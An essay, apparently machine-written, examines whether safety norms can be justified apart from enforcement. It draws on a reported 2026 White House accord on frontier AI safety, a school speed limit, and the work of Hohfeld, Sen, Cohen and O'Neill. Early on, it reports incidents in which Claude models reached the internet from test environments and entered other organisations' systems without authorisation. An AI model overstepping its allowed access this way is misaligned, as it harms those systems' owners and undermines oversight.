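# Justifying safety norms separately from the institutions that enforce them

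## What it means to separate a norm from its enforcement

A norm is a standard for what some class of agents must, may or must not do. Most of the norms people live under are tied to institutions. Legislatures write them, courts interpret them, and police officers or inspectors act when someone breaks them. Moral and political philosophers have long disagreed about how much norms depend on such institutions. Some hold that the reasons for a norm are independent of institutions, which mainly help people comply. Others think that without an institution there is no definite duty, or none that anyone has to honour.

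The disagreement matters in practice wherever people accept rules that nobody enforces. AI companies have accepted several such rules since 2023. The most prominent set is in a short statement of safety commitments that President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the text at length, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.

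Six companies signed. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed, but sources differ on which of his companies he signed for. Reports from the days after the signing list xAI, his AI developer, while *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, his rocket company.

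The text begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that it should earn the trust of its customers and of the wider public as it does so. Then come four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
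2. An internal team, with the authority to do the job, checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The strength of the wording varies slightly between reports. Free Press Journal, carrying the news agency ANI, reports that companies "must" do these things, but the word is outside the quotation marks. Mascellino (2026) uses "should" in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

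Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Mascellino reports that they committed to them whether or not that happened.

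Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the commitments. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also suggested a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

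Early reactions to the framework differed. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had just signed, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg used the same words. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

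Critics objected to the lack of a penalty. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harms of AI. A *Newsweek* commentary, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, complained that the government was using morality to regulate a potentially devastating technology, and that few people associate morality with corporate boardrooms. Microsoft did not sign. In December it published *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that the law should make this testing mandatory.

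By then the accord included deadlines, which the September text lacked. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire their external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

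### Norm, ground, institution, enforcement

Taken on its own, the line about hacking states the norm that a company must keep its models from breaking into other people's systems. The ground of the norm, meaning the reasons that justify it, is presumably the interest that people who run or depend on those systems have in keeping a stranger's software out. This ground is different from a company's motive for signing. A company might sign to please the president or to calm its customers, and the norm would be just as well justified.

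An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules that can assign duties, interpret norms, monitor conduct or impose penalties. The accord contains many institutions. Of its four layers, only the internal controls deal with the models directly. The rest of the document is about the people who check those controls and the people who oversee that checking.

The accord lacks enforcement, meaning penalties, coercion or the loss of benefits that make compliance more likely. An auditor who finds that a company's controls do not work and writes to the board has monitored the company, and perhaps embarrassed it, but enforcement requires that somebody stands to lose money, a job or a licence over the finding. A board might provide some enforcement inside a company, since it can dismiss an executive, but that would be the board's own decision. The complaint that nobody enforces the accord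 is therefore different from the complaint that no institution is behind it, and only the first fits the accord well.

### A speed limit outside a school

The word "enforcement" covers both a penalty and someone to impose it, and each needs its own defence. This is easier to see in an everyday rule than in the accord.

Suppose a town sets a limit of 20 miles an hour outside a primary school. The case for the limit is that children step into the road without looking, a slower car stops sooner and hits less hard, and the driver loses perhaps half a minute. This case does not rely on there being a fine for speeding.

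Now the town wants to fine speeding drivers $100. To justify the fine, it needs new premises: that fines slow people down, that a speed bump would not work as well, and that $100 is a fair penalty for the offence. A year in prison would probably slow drivers down even more, but almost nobody would defend it. On a street where everyone already drives slowly past the school, the limit could be sound even though the fine served no purpose.

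A father who stops a car doing 30 in a 20 zone and demands the $100 fine is applying the right rule and asking for the right sum, but he has no right to collect it. He lacks legitimacy, the right to make and apply rules, which a police force or a court can have. Legitimacy is distinct from the merit of the rules and doesn't guarantee it. A properly elected council can still set a bad rule, such as a 20 limit on an empty motorway.

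The example makes norms and institutions look easier to separate than they are. The danger to children is a reason to drive slowly, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 20 rather than 19 or 22. Somebody had to pick a number, and both drivers and parents are better off with one public limit than with each driver's private estimate. By picking 20, the council helped set the content of the rule before any question of fines came up.

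### Rights, powers and duties

Philosophers of law describe the gap between a rule and its enforcer more exactly with a vocabulary from Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the 1910s. *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (Kramer 2025) gives a compact account of it. Hohfeld developed the vocabulary for law, but moral philosophers use it too.

A claim-right is a right that one party holds against another who owes a matching duty, and neither the right nor the duty can exist without the other. In Kramer's example, John has a claim-right against Mary to be paid £100, so Mary owes John a duty to pay him that amount.

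A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is an ability to change somebody's legal position by doing something. A police officer exercises one by writing a ticket, because the driver then owes $100 that she didn't owe before. Hohfeld's main complaint was that lawyers call both claim-rights and powers "rights" and then argue from premises about one to conclusions about the other. The father at the roadside makes this mistake, because a child's claim-right that drivers not endanger her does not by itself give anyone the power to fine them.

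Kramer allows in passing for a legal duty that is "wholly unenforceable", so in his view an individual duty can exist without an enforcer, even in law. But he also follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in holding that no system of government could last for long if it failed to give effect to the basic duties against serious mistreatment.

Another of Kramer's cases bears on voluntary commitments. Melanie supposedly has a legal claim-right that Luke not punch her in the face, but Luke can cancel it just by clenching his fist. Kramer argues that she never had the right, because it disappears in exactly the situation it was for. The same argument would count against any pledge that a company may drop at the moment it wants to break it. This objection has nothing to do with penalties, since a pledge that carries no penalty could still be one the company is not free to cancel at will.

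Duties also differ in how much they leave open. A perfect duty fixes what someone owes and who owes it, as with Mary's debt of £100 to John. An imperfect duty leaves some choice over how, when or for whom to act. The usual example is the duty to help people in need, where a person may choose the cause, the amount and the occasion. The duty is still binding, because someone who never helps anybody has failed in it. But it is hard to identify a victim of that failure, since no particular hungry person had a right to a particular meal.

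The accord contains something close to each. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" specifies a company, an act and a date, so anyone can check on 1 January whether it was done. "Implement robust internal controls" leaves nearly everything to the company's judgment. It is also unclear who would hold the claim-right corresponding to either commitment, since the text mentions the American people, the world, customers and the public.

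### Three forms of the separability claim

The dispute is about the separability claim, which holds that one can establish a norm's ground without reference to the institutions that implement it. People who assert or deny this claim may mean any of three things.

One question is whether the norm already existed. Did drivers have a duty to slow down near the school before the council put up a sign? Did OpenAI have a duty to keep its models out of strangers' systems on 28 September, the day before the signing? Those who think it did will see the accord, on this point, as acknowledging an existing duty, while those who think it didn't must trace the duty to the signing or to some law, or deny that there is one.

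A norm's content may also depend on an institution. Perhaps companies have always had a duty to take care, but that leaves open how much testing is enough and whether an auditor is "independent" if the company picks and pays her. Concern for public safety doesn't determine a date of 31 December, just as concern for children doesn't determine a speed limit of 20 miles an hour. The companies and a government task force had to settle the dates together. One could think that a conscientious engineer could work out most of the rest alone, or that it stays open until a body with the authority to decide has done so.

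The last is binding force. Even when a norm exists and is clear, an agent might have an excuse for not following it in a particular situation. For example, a driver may slow to 20 while a lorry close behind her shows no sign of slowing. A company that spends months on controls while its competitors skip them may feel it is in a similar position. Both lack assurance, meaning good reason to expect that others will comply if they do. People disagree about whether a lack of assurance cancels a duty, weakens it or only makes it harder to fulfil.

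The answers need not match. Someone could hold that the duty not to endanger people exists before any institution does, that it has little definite content until an authority supplies some, and that it binds even when everyone else ignores it.

Someone who repeats the slogan that an unenforced rule is empty could be denying any of these, or could just be predicting that people will break the rule. In much of the argument over the accord, people confuse that prediction with the philosophical claim. Pascal's remark was about what will reduce harm, while Trump's phrase, taken literally, was about what the companies are obliged to do. Both men could be right, since a company can be morally bound by a commitment and ignore it anyway. Evidence that companies break their pledges would support Pascal without refuting Trump. To refute Trump, a critic would have to show that the duty never existed,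 that it was too vague to break, or that it lapsed when others failed to keep it.

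## The case that a norm can be justified before any institution exists

### Criticising an institution from outside

When people call a law unjust, they judge it by a standard that can't come from the law itself. Critics can condemn a judge who takes bribes by citing her court's own rules, but they can't use those rules to show that the rules are bad.

The standard used to criticise an institution's rules might come from another institution. For example, judges in Strasbourg hold national laws to the European Convention on Human Rights. But people criticise the Convention too, which requires a further standard. Unless the chain of standards is circular or endless, somebody eventually relies on a standard that no institution supplied. This argument from criticism is the simplest case for the separability claim.

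An example from Adam Smith, quoted in Amartya Sen's *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), suggests that critics can do more than apply the customs they grew up with. Almost all the ancient Greek states let parents abandon unwanted newborns to hunger or wild animals. Smith thought that long custom had misled even the philosophers, since Aristotle wanted magistrates to encourage the practice on many occasions and Plato never condemned it. An Athenian who objected could not have taken her objection from the law or custom of her city. If she was right anyway, a standard can hold where no surrounding institution supports it. Someone who ties every norm to an institution could consistently reply that she wasn't right and that infanticide merely offends people now, but that is hard to accept.

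The rules in the Athenian case were bad, but *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example in which the rules are as good as possible. Even if everyone complies with the best possible system of punishment, it will sometimes punish an innocent person. That outcome is still unjust in some sense, and it counts when people decide whether to reform the system.

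The argument from criticism does not specify what the independent standards are, and a norm about testing AI models might not be one of them. Some philosophers also think the purpose of a practice can supply the standard for criticising it, a view known as practice-dependence.

### Rights without laws

Sen, an economist and philosopher, thinks that human rights, one large group of these standards, are ethical demands that exist with or without a law. H. L. A. Hart had written that people speak of their moral rights mainly when they want the law to include them. Sen agrees that moral rights often inspire legislation, but he denies that they are just "laws in waiting". In his view, declaring a human right means saying that some freedom is so important that other people must consider what they can reasonably do to protect it.

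For Sen, a freedom can ground a human right only if it is important enough and other people can make a difference to it. Freedom from assault and the freedom to get medical care for a serious illness meet both conditions. The freedom not to receive regular calls from neighbours one detests isn't important enough. Tranquillity may be extremely important to someone, but Sen excludes it because other people can do little to provide it.

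Sen tests whether a proposed right is genuine by asking whether it would survive open and informed public discussion. He doesn't require that people already agree on it, since those who live under a repressive government may never have heard the arguments. He also wants the discussion to include people from other countries, because a society can fail to see what is wrong with its own habits, as Athens did. He rejects the idea that only the West values this kind of debate, and points out that the Indian emperor Ashoka tried to lay down rules for respectful public argument in the third century BCE.

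A norm passes this test if it would survive if people could talk freely. Open discussion needs institutions such as a free press, but the test doesn't require them to exist already. A right could pass in a country that has no free press, although its citizens would have trouble finding that out.

People can also promote a right without passing a law, and Sen thinks that for some rights legislation is the wrong approach. They can recognise the right publicly, as the United Nations did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, or agitate for it by monitoring violations and shaming the people responsible. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan is a private organisation with no special legal status, but Sen calls it remarkably effective at identifying abuses and defending vulnerable people.

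One of his examples is a wife's right to be consulted in family decisions. In a traditionally sexist society this could matter enough to be a human right, but even its supporters may not want the police to arrest a husband who ignores it. Another is a slow speaker's right not to be snubbed by a faster one at a public meeting. This right matters for the slow speaker's self-respect and for the public good, but it would make a poor criminal law.

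These examples separate a right cleanly from its enforcement, but less cleanly from institutions in general, because marriage is an institution and a public meeting has roles and rules. A defender of separability has to argue that the wife's right rests on something wider, such as the importance of having a say over one's own life, and that marriage is only a setting in which it applies.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, would have rejected all of this. In an attack on the French declaration of the rights of man, written in 1791 and 1792, he called natural rights "simple nonsense" and the claim that no law could take them away "nonsense upon stilts". He thought a right was "the child of law", so an imaginary law could only produce an imaginary right.

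Sen replies that Bentham was wrong to fault declarations of rights for lacking the force of statutes, since they were never meant to be statutes. The fair comparison is between an ethics that gives basic importance to people's freedoms and Bentham's own ethics, which gives it to utility. Bentham could use the principle of utility to judge what parliaments did without any parliament having enacted it. So although he denied that there were rights before law, he accepted a standard that was independent of law, which is all the argument from criticism requires.

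Bentham also argued, more persuasively, that a reason for wanting a right is not itself a right, just as hunger is not bread. This has some force when the right is to something that another person must supply. Someone starving in a country with no system of relief has an excellent reason to want one, but it isn't obvious what she gains from being told that she already has a right to relief. Onora O'Neill makes a related objection, that such rights need an institution to settle who owes what. Sen responds by defending duties that are only loosely specified. Bentham's argument is much weaker against duties of restraint, because a driver can slow down, or a company can decide not to run a dangerous test, without anyone having to build an institution first.

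### Cohen's argument about facts

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a more general argument in *Facts and Principles* (2003), which he later expanded in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. He argued that anyone who thinks facts support her principles must also accept some principle that rests on no facts. Cohen defines a principle as a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any other kind of truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle (quoted in Mandle 2009, *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*).

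Ronzoni and Valentini discuss one of Cohen's examples in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Suppose someone believes that we should keep our promises because people can't safely pursue their projects otherwise. If asked why that fact is a reason to keep promises, she might answer that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She could still believe this even if she learned that broken promises never got in anyone's way.

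Perhaps this new principle rests on another fact, for instance that people can be happy only if they can pursue their projects. But that fact matters only if we should promote people's happiness, and *that* principle may not rest on any fact.

The general argument has three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which someone could still accept if the fact turned out to be false.
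3. The search for more basic principles comes to an end.

It follows that every principle that depends on facts also depends on one that doesn't. Cohen defended the last premise by saying that hardly anyone will believe in an infinite series of principles. He added that a person who had to go on explaining forever would not really know why she held her principles.

Cohen's argument also applies to speed limits, though he didn't mention them. The council's choice of 20 miles an hour is a fact in his sense. It can give drivers a reason to drive at 20 only if some further principle holds, perhaps that people should follow a fair public decision when they need a common rule. The council can't be the source of that principle, because without the principle, its decision would give nobody a reason to do anything.

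Some readers suspected a logical trick like the one in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In the dialogue, a tortoise won't accept an inference until Achilles adds the rule that makes it valid as a premise, then demands another rule for the new inference, and so on without end. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, quotes Cohen's reply that he asks only why a fact supports a principle, so his questions end at a principle that doesn't rest on any fact.

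Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, doubts that Cohen's series of principles ends. Cohen denies that a fact can support a principle by itself, and Ypi sees no good reason for him to let the last principle in the series support itself. If it can't, the series never ends. She may be right, but the series still wouldn't end in an institution, so her objection does little to help an opponent of separability.

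Mandle objects instead that Cohen seems to have no room for using particular judgments to support general principles. People are often surer that slavery is wrong than they are of any general principle of equality, so they may reasonably use the particular judgment to support the general one. The philosopher Tom Hurka answered in a comment on Mandle's post that we learn about gravity by watching balls fall, but gravity explains why they fall. In the same way, Cohen can let people discover a basic principle by thinking about cases, because his claim is about what explains what.

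Hurka's reply seems right, but even a sound version of the argument proves less about institutions than it first appears to.

Thomas Hobbes thought that there could be no injustice without a power to make and enforce law. A follower of his could still accept every step of this argument. The follower's basic principle might be "where there is a sovereign, obey it", which rests on no fact because it doesn't assume that a sovereign exists. Every concrete duty would then depend on an institution, even though the principle behind those duties would not. Showing that a safety norm is justified independently of institutions therefore requires an argument about safety itself.

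### Rules of regulation

Cohen was arguing against John Rawls, who asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. These imaginary people do know general facts about psychology and how societies work. Philosophers call this approach constructivism because it treats principles of justice as the product of a suitable procedure.

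Cohen thought such a procedure produces only what he called rules of regulation. A society adopts a rule of regulation for its effects, and it may weigh anything that matters, including stability and how easily people can check compliance. It doesn't adopt its fundamental principles this way, because it needs them to judge whether the effects are good. The 20 limit is a rule of regulation. "Drive at whatever speed is safe for the children who are there" comes closer to what matters, but drivers can read a number off a sign and the police can check a car's speed against it.

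Rawls's defenders have several answers. In *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, Mandle (2003) denies that Rawls held the view Cohen attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls and Cohen may have used "justice" differently. For Rawls, it concerned how people govern their dealings with one another, while for Cohen it ultimately concerned whether everyone gets their due, even where nobody could bring that about. Cohen anticipated the point about wording and said that the label didn't matter, since anyone who defends a rule of regulation will need principles of justice to do it.

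Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the series ends in a principle without facts, but they think this principle may be about how theorists should reason rather than how people should act. Their principle is, roughly, that a theory shouldn't start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. Nobody has conclusively proved or disproved that there are independent moral facts, so a theory of justice should rely instead on a procedure whose results everyone could accept. If somebody proposes that Rex should decide everything, the others will refuse, because they have no reason to think Rex knows better than they do.

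Intellectual modesty gives me a reason to hold my view less firmly if I can't prove it, but it takes another step to conclude that I owe a justification to everyone who disagrees before I act on it. That step looks like a principle about how to treat people, which is what Cohen expected to find. Ronzoni and Valentini concede that they haven't fully explained how methodological principles could generate a rule for action.

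The separability claim doesn't depend much on who is right. Rawls's choosers are imaginary, so his principles could be justified in a place that had no institutions yet. But the choosers have to consider the institutions that people might build, so institutions have some influence over the content of the principles.

A more practical worry is that principles without facts are too thin to judge a real rule. Enzo Rossi (2015), in *Facts, principles, and (real) politics*, argues that political theorists must choose between principles free of assumptions about human motivation and principles that reliably produce political judgments. Cohen partly conceded this. Mandle notes that Cohen wanted political philosophers to ask "not what we should do but what we should think". Cohen also found it bewildering to ask what principles we would accept for adults like us who lived for only 24 hours.

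But nobody has to judge a rule by a fact-free principle alone, because applying the principle brings in facts. Pogge distinguishes a principle that mentions facts from one that applies only if certain facts hold. "Don't endanger creatures that can feel pain" mentions a fact about creatures, but it doesn't assume that any exist. Combined with what we know about children and cars, it could rule out many actions.

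### What is wrong with endangering someone

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done something wrong, although it is hard to point to anyone he harmed. In an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death, but she seems to have done nothing wrong in turning it on. So the wrong of imposing a risk differs from the harm that sometimes follows, and a safety norm needs an account of that wrong.

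The simplest account adds up a norm's expected good and bad effects. Suppose there are 1,000 schools with 200 pupils each, and 200,000 cars a year drive the half mile past each school while children are around. (These numbers are invented.) If the cars drive at 30 miles an hour, ten children die each year across all the schools. If they drive at 20, two die. A single trip at 30 has a 1 in 20 million chance of killing a child, and slowing to 20 cuts each pupil's yearly risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000.

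Slowing to 20 adds 30 seconds to each trip, or about 1.7 million hours a year in total. That is about 24 years of drivers' time for each of the eight lives saved, which seems worth it when a child stands to lose 70 years or more. Slowing to 10 would add another 90 seconds a trip. Even if it saved both of the remaining children, it would take about 285 years of drivers' time for each life. On these numbers, a limit of 30 is too high and 10 is probably too low, and anyone could work this out before there was a council. The estimates are too rough to settle the exact limit.

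A well-known drawback of adding up benefits and harms across people is that a large enough benefit to one person can justify any disadvantage to another, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out. Adding up also treats risking one's own life for some gain the same as risking someone else's.

Many philosophers therefore start from rights. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right not to be exposed by others to risks of relevant harm, and that this right must be weighed against the rights of those who impose the risks. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing risk in terms of autonomy. If I lay a trap on a path, I have taken away a safe way for you to walk, even if you go another way.

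Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so a strict right against risk would forbid ordinary life. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways out. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. In the school example, a threshold of 1 in 50 million would rule out a trip at 30 and permit a trip at 20, but my only defense of that figure would be that it gives the answer I wanted. The second is to permit the risk and require compensation whenever someone infringes a right, which would leave a great many people owing each other small sums. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to the right unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

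Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, offers a way to avoid the threshold. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that the right gives way if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pupil who is at some risk from traffic also benefits from ambulances and school buses. This is plausible, but it weakens the separability claim because the exception depends on how a society actually distributes its risks, even though the right exists before any institution.

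Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, have to decide whether to ask before or after anyone is hurt. Beforehand, each pupil at a school with a 30 limit can complain only of a 1 in 20,000 risk. Once a child has been killed, her parents can compare her life with the half minute that a driver saved, and the driver has no answer. But the parents of the two children who die under a 20 limit can say much the same about the 90 seconds that drivers save by driving at 20 instead of 10. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging after the event as a viable option, but grants that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

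All these approaches are hard to use when nobody knows the probabilities, as is often true for a company with a new AI model. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes looking at whether people could repair the harm. On one version of the principle, it is wrong to risk more damage than anyone could realistically put right. If a model breaks into a clinic's network and scrambles the appointments, the staff can probably sort them out within days, but if it publishes the patients' records, nobody can make them private again. A developer would therefore need to take far more care to prevent the second harm, even without knowing how likely it was.

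Under each of these accounts, a company would be wrong to give a capable model access to the internet without checking whether it might attack other people's computers. The check is a small burden compared with the possible damage, and the people at risk gain little or nothing if the company skips it. That judgment doesn't depend on an accord or a regulator. But none of the accounts establishes that the company needs four layers of controls.

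## The objection that a duty nobody has been assigned is no duty

A company about to connect an untested model to the internet is plainly the one that should check it first. For other safety work, it is harder to say who should act. Outside audits of AI developers might protect many people, but that doesn't settle whether the developer, its customers or a government should pay for them. Some philosophers conclude that until an institution decides a question like this, nobody has a right to the audit.

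Onora O'Neill made the best-known argument of this sort, about human rights to food, health care and other goods, in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005). Philosophers call it the claimability objection because it makes a right depend on whether there is someone to claim it from.

### O'Neill's asymmetry

The argument has four steps:

1. A right needs a matching duty.
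2. A duty to provide goods or services can match a right only if particular agents bear it.
3. Outside special relationships, such as those between parents and children, it takes an institution to assign such a duty to particular agents.
4. So a universal right to goods or services exists only once an institution has set it up. Until then, people who proclaim the right are expressing an aspiration.

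In a passage Sen quotes, O'Neill complains that international charters proclaim such rights without connecting each right-holder to anyone who owes her anything. Supporters often say that these rights could be institutionalized. O'Neill replies that they must be, and that "if they are not there is no right".

The objection doesn't apply to liberty rights. Everyone can owe everyone else a duty not to torture them, since one person can fulfil that duty to everyone at once. When a guard tortures a prisoner, we know who violated the right without checking who had been assigned which duty. When someone starves, there may be no such culprit. Millions of people could have sent her food, but none of them could have fed everyone who was hungry, so it isn't clear that any of them wronged *her*.

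An obvious reply is that liberty rights need institutions too, because a right against assault is worth little in a city without police. O'Neill accepts that enforcing a liberty right requires assigned roles, but she distinguishes first-order duties to respect the right itself, such as not hitting people, from second-order duties to make sure others respect it, such as patrolling the streets or trying suspects. Somebody has to assign the second-order duties for any right. But even before there is a police force, a mugger has a first-order duty not to attack people, whereas nobody in particular has a first-order duty to feed a stranger.

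The philosopher Henry Shue thought it was a mistake to divide rights this way. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, explains that for Shue a right is a demand for a social guarantee against common threats, so a man in constant danger of assault doesn't enjoy his right against it even if nobody has hit him. Tomalty agrees that people care more about having the guarantee than about happening to avoid harm, but replies that violating a right is still worse than failing to prevent a violation. That seems correct, because a town that disbands its police acts foolishly but doesn't itself assault anyone.

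O'Neill denies that there is a right, but she accepts that people have an imperfect duty to help those in need, so her conclusion is narrower than the slogan that a duty nobody has been assigned is no duty. Tomalty adds that such a duty is just as stringent even though it is owed to nobody in particular. Hope (2013), in *Subsistence Needs, Human Rights, and Imperfect Duties*, similarly suggests that many of the most pressing demands of poverty are imperfect duties, which have no corresponding natural right.

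### Sen's reply

Sen agrees that rights come with duties but denies that the duties have to be perfect. His example is the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York. As he tells it, many people watched the attack from their apartments and did nothing. He finds three separate failures. The attack violated Genovese's freedom, and her right, not to be assaulted and killed. Her killer broke a perfect duty not to attack her. The onlookers broke an imperfect duty to consider seriously what help they could reasonably give.

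Historians have since found that far fewer neighbours saw the attack than newspapers first reported, and that some people tried to help. Sen's analysis still works if we treat the case as hypothetical, but the murder is poor evidence of how bystanders behave.

To give what Sen calls "reasonable consideration", a person has to weigh how important the threatened freedom is, how much difference she could make and what others are likely to do. She may decide that another obligation matters more, but she can't dismiss the threat as none of her business. Sen writes that "loosely specified obligations must not be confused with no obligations at all". He adds that even the law tolerates some looseness. France makes it a crime in some situations not to give reasonable help, although lawyers have argued a good deal about how to apply the rule.

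The Genovese case supports Sen less than it seems to. The right against assault is a liberty right, so it already had an identifiable violator, and O'Neill could classify the neighbours' duty as second-order. The case shows that a right can have imperfect duties alongside a perfect one. Defending a right to food would take a further argument, because when a harvest fails there may be no attacker, and bystanders' imperfect duties would have to support the right alone.

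Sen also replies that if a right goes unmet because no institution can deliver it, people may have a duty to build one. The political theorist Maurice Cranston had dismissed economic rights partly because poor countries could not afford to provide social security and paid holidays. Sen answers that no country can completely protect its citizens from assault either, so if rights had to be completely feasible, liberty rights would be ruled out too.

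O'Neill's supporters can answer, as Bentham might have, that hunger is reason enough to build an institution, even if nobody has a prior right to food. But the practical disagreement may be small. Tomalty accepts the claimability objection and still argues that there ought to be a *legal* right to subsistence, because desperately poor people can't securely enjoy the rights they already have. For example, a hungry person might agree to let someone torture her in exchange for food, and banning the bargain would leave her hungry. Tomalty and Sen therefore both want the institution, but they disagree about whether people who go without food in the meantime are missing something they already had a right to.

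### Whether every right needs someone who owes it

Tomalty (2014), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, distinguishes two ways to resist O'Neill. One can deny that a right must be claimable to exist, or argue that the right to subsistence is claimable. She rejects both on the usual understanding of that right, but thinks a different, "practical" interpretation could rescue the right.

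Her chapter on subsistence gives two reasons to take the condition seriously. First, what a person can claim depends on whom she is claiming it from. Tomalty has a claim to a suitable workspace against her employer but not against her neighbour, so it makes little sense to ask whether the claim is justified before knowing who would have to provide the workspace. Second, people normally think they can demand compensation when someone violates their rights, and may sometimes use force to prevent the violation, but neither is possible if nobody knows who the violator would be.

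Rettig's *The Claimability Condition* (2019) adds that rights are supposed to guide action, and that a right can't do this if it is unclear who has to act. This is a good objection to a right that consists only of an unmet interest. It is less convincing against Sen, whose duty of consideration requires everyone to do something, even if only to ask whether they can help.

Etinson's *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that O'Neill aims the objection at the wrong rights. Whether someone can claim a right depends on more than who bears the duty, so the objection applies most naturally to abstract rights, whether or not they are rights to welfare. For example, everyone may owe me respect for my privacy, but I still need to know whether my neighbour's doorbell camera violates it. A pupil's right to a hot lunch every school day is much more definite, although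 it is a right to goods. Etinson also doubts that a right must be claimable, and thinks abstract rights are coherent and useful.

The objection may instead be about correlativity, the requirement that each right match a duty, rather than about claiming. Preda argues in *Can there be positive human rights* that this is the convincing version. It seems a better way to put the objection, since a baby can't claim anything but her parents still owe her food.

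Perhaps the match between rights and duties can be looser than O'Neill thinks. *In Defense of Claim Rights* (Da Silva 2024) keeps the link but allows a duty to fall on a collective, or on any of several possible bearers. The right-holder has to explain why at least one member of an identifiable set of agents must act for her. So a person could be wronged by not getting a vaccine she needs, even if only a public health programme could supply it.

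Cruft (2022), in *On Rights, Human Rights, and Property*, proposes two ways to identify who bears a duty before any institution exists. The first is that humanity as a whole owes each person food. Collins (2016), in *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights*, rejects proposals like this because humanity has no procedure for making decisions, so it can't act. Blaming humanity when people go hungry also means blaming those who gave their fair share or more.

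Cruft's other, more promising proposal is that principles such as fairness, efficiency and proximity could determine who should help, and an agent might know what they require without anyone appointing her. If a child collapses next to a nurse on an empty beach, the nurse should help. But the principles can conflict. The nearest person may already have done more than her share, and the person who could help most easily may have had nothing to do with the problem. Somebody then has to decide which principle matters more.

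Cruft also explains why an imperfect duty is hard to match with a right. Suppose you must help some people in need but may choose which ones. You could fulfil that duty without doing anything for me, so it is hard to see how my needs could be the main reason you have it.

### A right to consideration

Collins agrees with O'Neill that there are no human rights to food or medicine as such, but she thinks Sen was close to discovering a different right. If you owe me only reasonable consideration, then I have a right to that consideration. She also thinks Sen left the duty too vague for anyone to claim, because he didn't specify what counts as reasonable.

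In her version, a person can make three demands of every other agent, including companies and governments. The agent must deliberate reasonably about what, if anything, to do to help people like them get some basic good. The agent must not treat that person inequitably in that deliberation. And if the agent concludes that it should do something, it must do it.

To remove the agent's discretion, Collins describes how it should deliberate. The agent starts with the measures it reasonably believes would help, discards any that might be wrong, and chooses the one with the highest expected value. If two measures tie, or the agent can't compare them, it should choose at random. A person torn between tutoring disadvantaged children and paying to treat children for intestinal worms should roll a die, so that the children who miss out can't complain that she followed a whim.

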